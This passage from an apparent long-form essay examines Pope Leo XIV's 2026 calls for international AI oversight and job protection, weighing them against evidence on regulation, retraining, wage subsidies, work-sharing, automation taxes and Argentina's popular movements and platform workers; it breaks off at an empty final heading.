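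### The institutions Leo wants

Leo ended his October address by saying that people already know many of the ethical principles for AI and now need institutions, especially effective international ones, to put them into practice. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) describes this as a call to identify such institutions. In the address, Leo did not specify whether existing organisations should do this work or governments should create new ones, and he called the challenge only "perhaps" the most urgent.

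Leo named three things these institutions would need. The table compares each with an international body that already does something similar in another field, though Leo did not make these comparisons himself.

| What Leo asks for | A comparable body | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | The International Civil Aviation Organization sets air safety standards, which countries put into their own laws | Who would write the standards, and whether they would bind companies |
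| Independent oversight | The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in countries that have agreed to it | Whether overseers could enter a company's offices or stop a release |
| Clear accountability, with remedies for harm | The European Court of Human Rights can order a state to compensate someone | Who would pay, and where a worker could bring a claim |

Leo told the politicians in August that oversight can work at local, national and international level, but he didn't say which level should do what. A rough division based on subsidiarity would let cities regulate shifts and countries regulate dismissals, while systems available worldwide over the internet would need some agreement between countries.

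Leo was most specific about weapons, encouraging the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He proposed nothing as definite for AI at work.

Any international body would also need powerful governments to cooperate, which is a weak point in the plan. Gioino (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*, notes that President Trump has pushed to loosen federal AI rules. Vice President JD Vance praised the encyclical, while others in the Trump administration dismissed the warning. An agency without the United States could still set standards, but it would have little power over most of the leading AI companies.

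### Whether governments would decide better

Even people who distrust AI companies may doubt that officials would do better. Regulators usually know less than the firms they regulate and pay their experts less. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. But few people concluded that Boeing should have certified its aircraft without a regulator. Governments can also hire experts, as Britain has done at its AI Security Institute, where researchers test new models. Labour inspectors can check whether a dismissed worker had a hearing without understanding neural networks.

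Timing is a harder problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, before anyone knows what harm it will do, and that by the time people know, they depend on it. Leo's answer is caution, and in a line of the encyclical that he quoted on 28 August, he says that asking for rigorous checks, and sometimes for slower adoption, does not mean opposing progress.

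Slower adoption also harms people, such as a patient who would have had an earlier diagnosis. Leo can't dismiss this harm, because he also teaches that justice requires access to the benefits of innovation, including medical care. His position therefore supports delay where a mistake would be grave or hard to reverse, but gives much less support for delaying a program that helps a clerk draft letters.

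States also misuse software. From 2015 Australia's government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to estimate what welfare recipients owed by averaging their yearly income. The government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who didn't owe it, and many had to find old payslips to prove that. Governments could also use a power to regulate AI to censor it. Leo seems aware of the danger from governments. In October, his examples of people whom a system reduces to data were entries in a list of suspects and in a border control database, both of which governments keep. Independent oversight would have to cover ministries as well as companies. In Australia a court case forced the government to concede that one of its debts was unlawful, and the scheme soon collapsed, but the concession came only in 2019, four years after the scheme began.

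Economists also object that rules tend to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established firms seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. These firms stand to gain enough from a rule to lobby hard for it, while each consumer loses too little to fight back.

There is some evidence for this in technology. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied Google's app store before and after Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018. About a third of apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data, which the law was meant to discourage, but others were probably useful. Legal costs are harder to bear for two students with a good idea than for a large company, which can spread them over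 millions of customers.

Lawmakers can exempt small firms, as the European Union did when it limited its Digital Markets Act to the largest platforms. Such exemptions work well for rules about market power or very expensive AI models, but badly for rules about dismissals, since a worker can lose a job because of a faulty program at a small company as well as at a large one. Simple duties, such as giving a worker reasons and a hearing, would burden small firms less than long technical audits.

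These objections show that "the state should regulate AI" is too vague to be good advice, though not that companies should decide alone. Leo has mostly left the details to others.

### Company leaders who ask for rules

Some of the people Leo wants to restrain asked for restraint themselves in 2026. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter that asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

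In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. These proposals are more precise than any of Leo's, and they include the independent oversight that Leo asked for.

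Their support weakens the claim that only people who don't understand AI want to regulate it. It is less useful against Stigler's argument, which implies that the largest firms will ask for rules. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The charge may be partly right even if Amodei is sincere, because a rule can reduce a real danger and also protect the company that proposed it. Compulsory paperwork for everyone would suit the leading laboratories better than a government power to block training, which would restrict them because they train the most powerful models.

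Under Leo's principle, company leaders should give evidence about such laws but not write them. Their proposals also cover only part of his concern, because they deal mainly with what very powerful AI systems might do. A company could comply with all of them and still sell software that fires warehouse workers without a hearing.

### The Church's authority to judge

A pope has no technical authority over AI, and Leo's degree in mathematics doesn't change that. If he said that a certain type of model was unsafe, engineers would have no reason to believe him. John Paul II acknowledged a similar limit in *Centesimus annus* (1991), where he wrote that the Church has no economic models to present and that these must come from people dealing with the problems in their own circumstances. Leo has mostly kept within this limit. AI researchers, in turn, have no special authority over questions outside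 engineering, such as whether a worker deserves a hearing before she loses her job.

Some experts agree with Leo, including Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who attended the October meeting. In *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026), he endorsed all five of Leo's points and called him by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders. Marcus has criticised the AI industry for years, so his approval is weak evidence of what other researchers think.

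Christopher Hale, a political consultant who writes a newsletter about the pope, told Gioino that Leo is an unfamiliar opponent for Silicon Valley because nobody can buy him off. Hale also thinks religious language can bring criticism of AI to people who would ignore it from the left. Leo's independence from the industry makes him harder to corrupt, which is an advantage in a debate where many people have money at stake. But it doesn't make him more likely to be right, and a popular moral message can spread just as easily when it is mistaken.

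A more uncomfortable question, which critics may reasonably ask, is why the Church should lecture companies about accountability. For decades bishops dealt with sexual abuse by priests internally, and much of the truth came out only through journalists, courts and public inquiries. Yet that history also strongly supports what Leo is asking of companies, since the bishops had believed they could be trusted to judge themselves.

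## What governments, employers and unions are asked to do for jobs

Rules about how employers use AI can protect people from unfair decisions, but they don't create work. A bank could give every clerk a proper hearing and still dismiss them all. Leo also wants governments to make access to work a priority. At UCA he made separate requests of governments, employers and unions, and *Magnifica Humanitas* adds other measures.

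### Access to work as a test of an economy

This standard was already in *Caritas in veritate* (2009), where Benedict XVI asked governments to keep prioritising steady employment for everyone. Leo applies it to automation, and treats access to work as both an aim of policy and a way to judge a whole model of development.

Whether a country passes depends on what counts as access to work. Full employment, which Leo asked for at UCA, allows for some unemployment, because some people are always between jobs. In *Full Employment in a Free Society* (1944), the British economist William Beveridge gave a classic definition: there should always be more vacant jobs than people looking for one. He expected about 3% of workers to still be unemployed at any time.

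Argentina's unemployment rate of 7.9% is well above that, but the larger problem is the kind of work people have. *Magnifica Humanitas* calls for labour policies that promote "continuity and the quality of employment", so a country where 45% of workers have informal jobs would fall short even if unemployment fell to 3%. Informal work has been widespread in Argentina for decades, under Peronists and their opponents, so more than one economic model has failed by Leo's standard.

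The test can also be too easy to pass. The Soviet Union reported almost no unemployment, partly because its factories kept workers they didn't need. Those jobs wouldn't meet Leo's standard, since he thinks a job should let people contribute something, but the number of people employed doesn't show whether they do.

Leo wants other measures to complement GDP and show how laws affect the dignity of work, inequality and the environment. He also rejects the idea that the poor should wait for growth to reach them "eventually", and says that theories promising automatic prosperity have often proved illusory. Defenders of growth could reply that Argentina's unemployment rate fell from over 20% in 2002 to about 8% within six years, mainly because of fast economic growth. That is a good reason to want growth, which Leo doesn't oppose, but it is weaker evidence that unemployment would also fall if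 the growth came from employers needing fewer clerks.

### What the state should and shouldn't do

In the encyclical, Leo gives the state a duty to foster conditions favourable to employment, promote work where it is lacking and defend it in a crisis. He doesn't go so far as to say that a right to work obliges the state to employ anyone who can't find a job. His description of the state's duty closely follows John Paul II's *Centesimus annus*, which says in the same passage that a state could not directly guarantee work for every citizen without controlling all of economic life.

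Kathpress quotes Leo as saying that the state should take on the tasks that smaller bodies cannot fulfil, a principle known as subsidiarity. For example, if a call centre in Córdoba closes, the company and the union might arrange transfers to its other offices, and the province might pay a local college to retrain the remaining workers. The national government would step in if fifty call centres closed in the same year.

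At UCA he also asked for stable policies. Argentina's economic rules often change with the government, and an employer deciding whether to take on an apprentice for four years needs to know what the fourth year will cost.

The encyclical's economic chapter is more detailed than the speech. Leo writes that it is no longer possible to rely solely on the market's "invisible hand". He wants the weakest to pay less tax and people with greater resources to pay more. He also calls for investment in skills and infrastructure, credit for businesses that create jobs instead of finance for its own sake, and international cooperation, because many economic decisions cross borders. He gives no tax rates or budgets, and says that no universal solution exists because automation affects rich and poor regions differently.

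Leo's most demanding proposal is that every introduction of automation or AI should come with "verifiable measures" to protect workers' employment, retraining and participation. He writes that it isn't enough to react once jobs have disappeared. Taken literally, the proposal would require a bakery with three staff to have a plan before it used a chatbot to answer customers' messages. But Leo calls it "one viable path", which leaves room for a law that applies only to large employers or large changes.

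### Profit and the "structure of sin"

Leo's harshest words at UCA were for employers that make profit their only criterion of success. El Pregonero quotes him as saying that such a company dehumanises itself and becomes "a structure of sin that generates exclusion". InfoVaticana's *El Papa, ante empresarios y sindicatos en Argentina* (2026) put the phrase in its headline.

His audience included people who make such decisions. Punto Biz's *En la UCA, el Papa le habló a una selección de empresarios* (2026) lists among them Marcos Bulgheroni of the oil company Pan American Energy, Gustavo Weiss of the construction chamber and Javier Bolzico of the Argentine banks' association. Construction has lost about a sixth of its registered jobs since late 2023, and banks employ many of the clerks whose work AI can do.

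John Paul II made "structures of sin" part of Catholic social teaching in *Sollicitudo rei socialis* (1987). In Catholic doctrine only a person can sin, because sin requires a free choice. A structure of sin is an arrangement that grew out of many people's wrong choices and makes further wrong choices easier. John Paul II thought an all-consuming desire for profit and a thirst for power often lay behind such arrangements.

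Suppose a bank pays its branch managers a bonus for cutting staff costs. A manager who would rather retrain a clerk loses money by doing so, and her colleagues notice. After a few years the branches have replaced most of their clerks with software, although none of the managers wished the clerks harm. Under John Paul II's teaching, the people who designed the bonus can't simply blame the system, because individuals remain responsible for creating and maintaining such structures.

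Milton Friedman made the opposing case in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970). He argued that an executive who spends company money on a social aim is in effect taxing shareholders without having been elected. Profit is also informative, because a company that makes a loss usually uses up resources worth more than its customers think its products are worth.

The Church accepts much of this. *Centesimus annus* calls profit a sign that a business is functioning well, and Leo objected only to making it the sole criterion. Friedman wanted companies to keep to the rules of the game, so his argument works best when those rules already deal with the harm. It gives a company no reason to prevent harm that the law doesn't yet cover, as is often the case with a new technology.

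Competition is a bigger problem for Leo. If one bank keeps clerks it doesn't need while its rivals cut theirs, it will have higher costs and may have to close branches. Appeals to employers' consciences will therefore achieve most where companies have money to spare. Elsewhere an industry-wide rule would do more, because no bank would lose customers by following it. Leo seems to see this, since the encyclical asks politicians, unions, businesses and scientists to develop "shared regulations and protections" quickly.

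### Enrique Shaw

Leo's example of a good employer was Enrique Shaw, who ran the Rigolleau glassworks south of Buenos Aires and in 1952 founded an association of Christian business executives. Its current president, Víctor Valle, was in the audience. According to El Pregonero, Leo quoted Shaw's belief that a business should be "a true community of people called to grow together".

Leo had already praised Shaw in a November 2025 message to a conference of Argentine industrialists, saying Shaw's life showed "one can be both a businessman and a saint", as Catholic Connect's *Pope Leo calls for economy rooted in human dignity* (2025) reports. He added that economic efficiency and faithfulness to the Gospel are not opposed.

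In the best-known story about Shaw, as told by his admirers, the firm's American shareholders wanted to dismiss about 1,200 workers in 1961, and Shaw, already ill with cancer, persuaded them to accept a plan that kept everyone on. When he needed transfusions, hundreds of workers came to give blood.

Shaw's story is impressive, but it is only a partial guide to automation. His factory faced a slump, and an employer who keeps staff through a slump needs them again when orders return. A bank whose software does the work of 40 clerks will still not need them next year. Rigolleau was also a leading producer in a country that kept out most foreign manufactured goods, so it could more easily afford to keep staff than an Argentine factory that now competes with imports. Shaw's example better supports a duty to look for alternatives before dismissing anyone than a rule that no job may ever disappear.

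### Unions and the workers they leave out

Leo wants unions to oppose the treatment of labour as a commodity and to reach out to workers in insecure and informal jobs. The encyclical also tells them to be open to new types of employment.

This would require unions to act against some of their interests. Argentine unions negotiate for registered workers and run health insurance schemes that depend on payroll contributions. A street vendor pays none, so a union that admits him gains a member who needs a lot of help and brings in little money. Economists also point out that union members may want high wages and strong protection even if employers then hire fewer outsiders.

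Unions in other countries have managed to organise domestic and informal workers. In Uruguay, where Leo had been a few days earlier, the domestic workers' union has negotiated national pay agreements since 2008. The employers were thousands of separate households, so a housewives' association agreed to bargain for them. The Self-Employed Women's Association in India has organised street vendors and home workers since 1972 and has more than two million members. In Argentina, informal workers have mostly formed their own organisations.

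American dockworkers provide a good example of bargaining over automation in advance. In 1960, when shipping containers were about to replace most loading by hand, the West Coast union agreed to let employers mechanise. In return, the employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund that guaranteed incomes and financed early retirement. The ports became far more efficient and the union's established members did well. But the deal protected only fully registered dockworkers and left out the second tier of men who worked alongside them, which is the kind of omission Leo was warning the unions about.

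### The six initiatives of September 2026

Leo wants employers and unions to negotiate such things. In September he backed an international agenda of six initiatives on automation, which Perfil reported on the 17th.

The initiatives most likely came from a meeting called "Fratelli tutti: North-South socio-environmental dialogue", whose participants Leo had received at the Vatican five days before. This is an inference from the matching dates and subjects. The Latin American bishops' council (CELAM) and the US bishops' conference organised the meeting, and the Pontifical Commission for Latin America promoted it. Leaders of union confederations and employers' chambers from across the Americas took part, along with development banks, universities and foundations, according to InfoVaticana's *León XIV reclama ante empresarios, sindicatos y organismos internacionales un desarrollo* (2026).

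Leo told the participants that dialogue has to continue when interests conflict and that decisions require "concrete sacrifices". *Pope Leo calls for 'culture of negotiation'* (O'Connell, 2026) describes the meeting as the fourth in a series inspired by Francis's encyclical *Fratelli tutti*. A pope's support for this kind of agenda encourages the people working on it, but it doesn't make each item Catholic doctrine, and Catholics remain free to disagree with particular measures.

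### Turning the principles into policies

Governments and economists have proposed many ways to protect people from automation. Leo has asked for some of them in general terms and has said nothing about others.

| Policy | Leo's position | What he leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Endorses it, and says workers shouldn't bear the whole cost | Who pays, and which skills to teach |
| Involving workers before automation | Endorses it | Whether workers can only advise or can also block a change |
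| Wage subsidies | Doesn't name them, but wants the state to foster conditions for hiring | Whether to subsidise wages at all |
| Public employment | Doesn't name it, but wants the state to promote work where it is lacking | Whether the state should be the employer |
| Shorter hours | Asks only for a balance between work, leisure and rest | Any limit on the working week |
| A tax on automation | Doesn't propose one, but wants taxes to correct concentrations of wealth | What to tax, and how much |

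Employers often fear that involving workers in decisions will scare off investment. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested this in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), using a 1994 German reform that ended workers' right to a third of board seats, but only in newly founded stock corporations. They compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. The board seats had no clear effect on wages, employment or profits, and companies that had them did not invest less. A minority of seats gives workers only modest power, though, and a right to veto new software might have very different results.

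### Evidence on retraining

Retraining is the most popular proposal, and it works moderately well. *What Works?* (2018), by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber, combined more than 200 studies of programmes for unemployed people. On average, the programmes had almost no effect on employment in the first year, when trainees have less time to look for work, but had clearer benefits after two or three years. Training did better in the long run than job-search help alone.

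Most of these programmes were not for people with long careers. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) is closer to the case Leo has in mind. It examines a US programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Some officials approved applications more readily than others, so whether similar workers got in depended partly on luck. Those who got in earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than those who were turned down. By the end of the decade, though, their annual earnings were no higher, perhaps because their new skills had become outdated.

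A programme in Córdoba, Argentina, used a lottery to select young people from poor families for a vocational course and a company internship. In *Long-Run Effects of Youth Training Programs*, María Laura Alzúa, Guillermo Cruces and Carolina Lopez (2016) found that formal employment was initially about 8 percentage points higher among the winners. That is a large effect in a country with so much informal work, but it later faded.

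AI makes it harder to choose what to teach. A course that turns a bank clerk into a bookkeeper may prepare her for another job that software is about to do. Training as an electrician or a nursing assistant looks safer for now, but it takes longer and many clerks wouldn't want the work. Leo asks for continuous training, which makes sense if skills go out of date quickly. But people in their fifties would then have to keep going back to class.

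### Evidence on wage subsidies and public jobs

A wage subsidy makes it cheaper to employ someone, usually through a payment to the employer or a cut in payroll taxes. Sweden roughly halved its 31% payroll tax on workers up to the age of about 26. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim (2019), in *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing*, estimate that this raised youth employment by 2 to 3 percentage points. The result is encouraging because the best evidence of harm from AI is for young people. But the tax cut was expensive, since the state gave up tax on every young worker, including those whom companies would have employed anyway.

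Argentine results are less promising. In the 1990s the government cut payroll taxes by different amounts in different regions. *Payroll Taxes, Wages and Employment* (Guillermo Cruces, Sebastián Galiani and Susana Kidyba, 2010) found that part of the saving went into higher wages, but the cuts had no significant effect on employment.

*Assisting the Transition from Workfare to Work*, by Emanuela Galasso, Martin Ravallion and Agustín Salvia (2004), describes an experiment in two oil towns in Neuquén. Some people on a public work scheme received a voucher that entitled any private employer who hired them to a generous subsidy. After eighteen months, 14% of them had a private job, against 9% of a comparison group, yet hardly any employers had claimed the subsidy. The voucher may have worked as a letter of introduction that gave people the confidence to ask for work. Many employers may not have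 claimed the subsidy because they would have had to register the worker.

Public employment goes further, because the state provides the job. During the crisis of 2002, Argentina paid unemployed heads of households 150 pesos a month for about twenty hours a week of community work or training. Galasso and Ravallion (2004) estimate in *Social Protection in a Crisis* that the scheme lowered the unemployment rate by about 2.5 percentage points and reduced extreme poverty. About half of the participants would otherwise not have been looking for work. Many people who were not strictly eligible also joined the scheme.

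A much smaller and better-funded scheme began in 2020 in Marienthal, the Austrian village where Marie Jahoda and her colleagues had studied mass unemployment in the 1930s. The regional employment service offered a paid job to everyone there who had been out of work for about a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the scheme in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (2022), partly by randomly choosing who would start first. Participants had more income and security than those still waiting, as well as more structure to their day, more social contact and a stronger sense of shared purpose. These are largely the benefits that Jahoda thought a job provides. Long-term unemployment in the village almost disappeared.

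This is some of the best support for Leo's priority, since it suggests that a public job can restore much of what people lose when they lose a private one. But it involved only a few dozen people in a rich country. In Argentina more than a million people are unemployed in the main cities alone, and the budget surplus after interest was 0.2% of GDP early this year. A scheme as large as the one in 2002 would need new taxes or cuts elsewhere.

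### Shorter hours and taxes on automation

Shorter hours would share out the remaining work. If AI saves 20% of the labour in an office, everyone can keep their job by working 32 hours a week instead of 40. Keeping weekly pay the same means raising hourly pay by 25%, but the employer's labour cost per unit of output doesn't change, because total pay and output both stay the same. The workers receive the whole gain from AI as free time. The employer can afford this only if competitors don't use the same gain to cut prices.

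West German unions tried something similar from 1985, negotiating a shorter standard week to create jobs. In *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* (1999), Jennifer Hunt found that people worked fewer hours and hourly pay rose enough to make up for it, but she found no sign of extra jobs. Shorter hours may still be worth having for people's health and families, which is closer to Leo's stated reason for wanting a balance between work and rest.

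A tax on automation would make replacing people more expensive. One argument for it is that tax systems already favour machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25% to 34% and equipment and software at about 5%. If a person and a program do a task equally well at the same cost before tax, the employer will choose the program. Governments could reduce this bias without a special tax on robots by taxing labour less.

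A special tax also needs a definition of automation. A single subscription, bought from a company abroad, may include both an AI agent that replaces a clerk and a spreadsheet that helps her work faster. The economists Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles nevertheless argue in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022) that a temporary tax can be justified while workers too old to change occupation are still in the labour force, and that it should end when they retire.

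### Protecting jobs or protecting workers

Many economists would object to Leo's whole approach and say governments should protect workers, not jobs. Countries become richer partly because people move from work that is no longer needed to work that is. If a bank has to keep 40 idle clerks, its customers pay for them, and a clinic that needs a receptionist can't hire one of them.

Research gives this objection some support. In *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (2007), David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler studied US states whose courts had made it riskier to dismiss staff. Companies there hired and dismissed fewer people, and their productivity seems to have fallen, although the economists call their findings tentative. The companies also came to use more capital per worker. So a law that makes staff harder to dismiss may encourage employers to buy machines, which its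 supporters do not want.

But protecting workers is harder than recommending it. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, followed experienced workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their companies were in trouble. Years later, they were still earning about 25% less than if they had kept those jobs. Few governments compensate people for nearly that much, so it can be rational for workers to resist a change that will make the country richer.

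Sweden comes closer than most countries to what Leo asks for. Employers there pay a small percentage of their wage bill into job-security councils, which they run jointly with unions. The councils start advising workers as soon as they get notice. The OECD's *Back to Work: Sweden* (2015) found that more than 85% of laid-off workers had another job within a year. The councils fit Leo's idea of subsidiarity very well, because employers and unions help workers without waiting for a ministry to act. Similar councils in Argentina would exclude everyone without a registered job unless the state paid to cover them.

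Leo writes that protecting employment opportunities must remain "the general rule" and that higher profits can't justify systematically sacrificing jobs. But he also accepts that every real transition involves disruption, and he wants help for people who change occupation, which suggests he doesn't expect every job to survive. These positions are consistent if the rule protects people's chances of having a job rather than their claim to a particular one.

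Suppose AI cuts the number of clerks a bank needs from 100 to 60. If the law forbids dismissals, the bank can still shrink by not replacing the 15% of clerks who leave each year, which takes about three years. Over that time, it spends roughly 58 years of one clerk's salary on staff it doesn't need. With the same money, it could dismiss 40 clerks at once and give each of them about 17 months' pay. Some clerks would gladly take the money, but a 58-year-old who doubts anyone else will hire her would rather stay.

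For a 22-year-old who wanted a job at the bank, the ban on dismissals is worse than dismissing 40 clerks at once, because the bank would hire nobody for three years. With the dismissals, it would hire about nine people a year to replace leavers, down from 15 before AI. Either way he has less chance of a job there, and the American payroll data suggest that AI has so far mostly harmed people like him. A government that took Leo's priority seriously would therefore have to spend some of its money on first jobs, through apprenticeships or a subsidy like Sweden's, even though young applicants, unlike the older clerks, have no union to speak for them.

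## Popular movements and the demand for land, housing and work

Like young job applicants, waste pickers, street vendors and women who cook in neighbourhood kitchens have no union. They have no employer to bargain with, and many have joined popular movements instead. Leo praised these organisations in Rome in October 2025 and again at UCA. Milei's government accuses some of their leaders of living off the poor.

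### Who the movements are

The movements grew out of the unemployment of the 1990s. After the government privatised the oil company YPF and the company dismissed most of its workers, residents of two oil towns in Neuquén blocked the roads in 1996 to demand jobs. Unemployed people elsewhere copied them, and governments responded with small payments for community work. The economic collapse of 2001 drove thousands more people to collect cardboard on the streets of Buenos Aires, although a rule from the last military dictatorship still prohibited it. The city legalised the trade in 2002.

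These waste pickers, or *cartoneros*, are the best-known members of the movements. A picker who works alone sells to the nearest scrap dealer at whatever price the dealer offers, while a cooperative can bale the cardboard and sell it to a paper mill by the truckload. Buenos Aires now pays cooperatives to do much of its recycling, and some have opened nurseries so that parents don't have to take small children on the night round.

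Many of the small farmers who grow the city's vegetables rent their plots on short leases, so they have little reason to build a decent house or plant trees that take years to bear fruit. Some have organised to sell directly to the public. Artisans and street vendors organise mainly over permits and places to sell. In poor neighbourhoods, women run kitchens and look after other people's children, often for no pay.

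Several of the largest movements formed the Unión de Trabajadores y Trabajadoras de la Economía Popular (UTEP) in 2019 as a union for people who have had to invent their own jobs.

Nobody knows exactly how many people the movements represent. By August 2021, 2.8 million people had signed up for a government register of workers in this "popular economy", but they could register without joining a movement. The official rate of informality implies that Argentina has more than nine million informal workers. UTEP therefore speaks for a large group, but it can't claim to speak for everyone without a formal job.

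### Where the demand comes from

As archbishop of Buenos Aires, Francis said open-air Masses for cartoneros. As pope, he invited popular movements to Rome in October 2014 for the first of several world meetings. The second took place in Bolivia in 2015. In *Encuentro de los Movimientos Populares* (Francisco, 2024), his speech for the tenth anniversary, he recalled that they had "planted a flag" at the first meeting with the words land, housing and work, and called all three sacred rights. He also complained that the Argentine government had paid for pepper spray instead of social justice.

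Francis had described the three demands more simply, as something any mother or father wants for their children. The line appears in *Los Encuentros Mundiales de Movimientos Populares Papa Francisco*, a book on the meetings from the Vatican's Dicasterio para el Desarrollo Humano Integral.

In Argentina, the demand has led to laws on work and housing. A 2016 law created a wage supplement for people in the popular economy. The movements also helped the government survey informal settlements, and in 2018 Congress passed a law to suspend evictions from them and begin transferring the land to residents. Both laws were passed under the conservative president Mauricio Macri, so the movements' demands are not simply a Peronist programme. The movements have achieved less on land, where Congress has never passed the small farmers' bill for state credit to buy plots.

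Milei rejects the idea behind these demands. He often attacks Eva Perón's saying that where there is a need, a right is born, arguing that needs are infinite and somebody has to pay for them. This is a fair objection to a right that would oblige the state to give everyone a house, but it is weaker against cheaper measures, such as giving squatters legal title to land they have lived on for years.

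Evidence from the outskirts of Buenos Aires suggests that land titles help poor families. In 1981 about 1,800 families, organised through a Catholic chapel, occupied wasteland there. They believed it belonged to the state, but it had private owners. Some owners later accepted compensation and others fought in court, so some families got titles and their neighbours didn't. In *Property Rights for the Poor* (2010), Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that families with titles improved their houses more and kept their children in school longer, but did not earn much more or find it much easier to borrow. In an earlier study with Rafael Di Tella, the two economists found that the new owners also held more pro-market beliefs.

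### Leo and the movements

Leo first met the movements on 23 October 2025. In *Address of Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the World Meeting* (Leo XIV, 2025), he told them "I am with you" and repeated that land, housing and work are sacred rights. He recalled that Leo XIII wrote *Rerum novarum*, "Of new things", about the condition of workers, not the new machines. He said that people at the centre of power associate "new things" with AI and robots, so he wanted to look at new things from the periphery.

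Leo said that phones, social networks and even AI are in the pockets of millions of people, including the poor, while many still lack land, food, housing and decent work. He also spoke of the minerals that new technology needs and warned that competition for lithium threatens the sovereignty of poor states. Argentina is one of the world's main lithium producers. He said that everyone should be involved in managing new technology, not only political, scientific or academic elites.

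He also said he supported the movements in particular because unions represent a shrinking share of workers and the social safety net is in crisis in many countries. He wanted the Church, which once helped to form union leaders, to accompany the popular movements in the same way. He thought their initiatives could become public policies and social rights, as the waste pickers' trade had already done in Buenos Aires.

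A year later, Leo met Argentina's movements at UCA, in the same hall as the employers and unions. Bastante places the meeting there in *León XIV reivindica, ante los Movimientos Populares, las tres ‘T’*, and the coverage of the visit mentions no separate one. Speakers from the popular economy gave some of the five testimonies described in Minuto Uno's *Los cinco testimonios que escuchó León XIV en su encuentro*. According to El Ciudadano's *León XIV* (2026), the experiences shared with the pope that day included urban recycling, helping people recover from addiction, and the organising of indigenous women.

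Leo called popular movements and informal workers "living expressions" of an active subsidiarity that Francis had defended, as Montiel reports in *El legado de Francisco*. He said they "do not wait passively" for the state's help but organise from below. By calling subsidiarity active, Leo stressed what people do for themselves, whereas the term usually comes up in arguments about what the state should leave alone.

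Neuquén al Instante's *Tierra, techo y trabajo* (2026) describes members of social organisations cheering from the back of the hall while Sandra Pettovello, the minister in charge of welfare, looked on with an unfriendly expression. She could have agreed with Leo's words about not waiting passively, since her government also wants people to depend less on the state. Leo's praise leaves out that many people in the movements have received state payments for years. A cook whose kitchen relies on donated labour and government rice, for example, is both organising from below and depending on the state.

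Diego Cabot (2026) argues in *Del pueblo fiel al bien común* that Leo's *Magnifica Humanitas* keeps Francis's vocabulary of the poor and of land, housing and work but shifts the emphasis towards the common good. The meeting at UCA in Buenos Aires fits that description. Francis had usually met the movements by themselves, whereas Leo met them together with bankers and union leaders and asked them all to cooperate.

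### What AI does to people without a formal job

Most informal workers have less to fear from AI doing their own jobs than from the people it could push into their trades.

Industrial robots have already had a similar effect. *The Impact of Robots in Latin America* (2023), by Irene Brambilla, Andrés César, Guillermo Falcone and Leonardo Gasparini, compares districts of Argentina, Brazil and Mexico between 2004 and 2016. Districts whose industries were adopting more robots had worse unemployment and informality than the others. The robots mainly replaced formal employees, especially young and semi-skilled ones, and informal work absorbed some of those who would otherwise have been unemployed. The figures may not apply to AI, which affects offices more than factories, but office workers who lose their jobs have much the same choices as factory workers.

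How much income existing workers lose to newcomers depends on the trade. If 100 cartoneros share the cardboard that a district throws away and ten more arrive, the average share falls by 9%, because the amount of cardboard stays the same. Vendors and hairdressers may do a little better, since lower prices can bring in new customers.

Some former clerks will work for an app. *Economía de plataformas y empleo* (2019), by Javier Madariaga and colleagues, estimated that about 160,000 Argentines, or 1% of those employed, earned money through digital platforms in 2018. The number is almost certainly higher now. For these workers, software already does much of what a boss does, including offering jobs, setting pay and closing accounts.

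In July 2018, experienced couriers for the delivery company Rappi organised a strike. They had been able to choose among the orders on their screens until the company began assigning orders automatically, and they complained that newcomers were getting the better ones. Some of them then founded a union and said that Rappi had blocked its leaders from the app. A judge ordered the company to let the leaders back in, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2019. As the courts applied the law, a courier could lose his income without anyone having to show that he had been dismissed.

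Uruguay has since addressed part of this problem with a 2025 law that requires platforms to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor and rate them, and gives workers a right to an explanation of decisions that affect them. The law covers the self-employed as well as employees, which matters because platforms usually deny being employers, but it doesn't guarantee workers enough orders to earn a living.

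AI also creates work for poor people, though not always good work. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang studied companies that label images to train AI systems, including one in Buenos Aires that recruited from poor neighbourhoods. The jobs gave some people their first formal contract. But clients decided what the labels meant, and workers had little chance to question instructions that seemed wrong. Involving more than the elites, as Leo wishes, would have to include workers like these, who know from daily practice where a system's categories don't fit.

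### Whether the tools help

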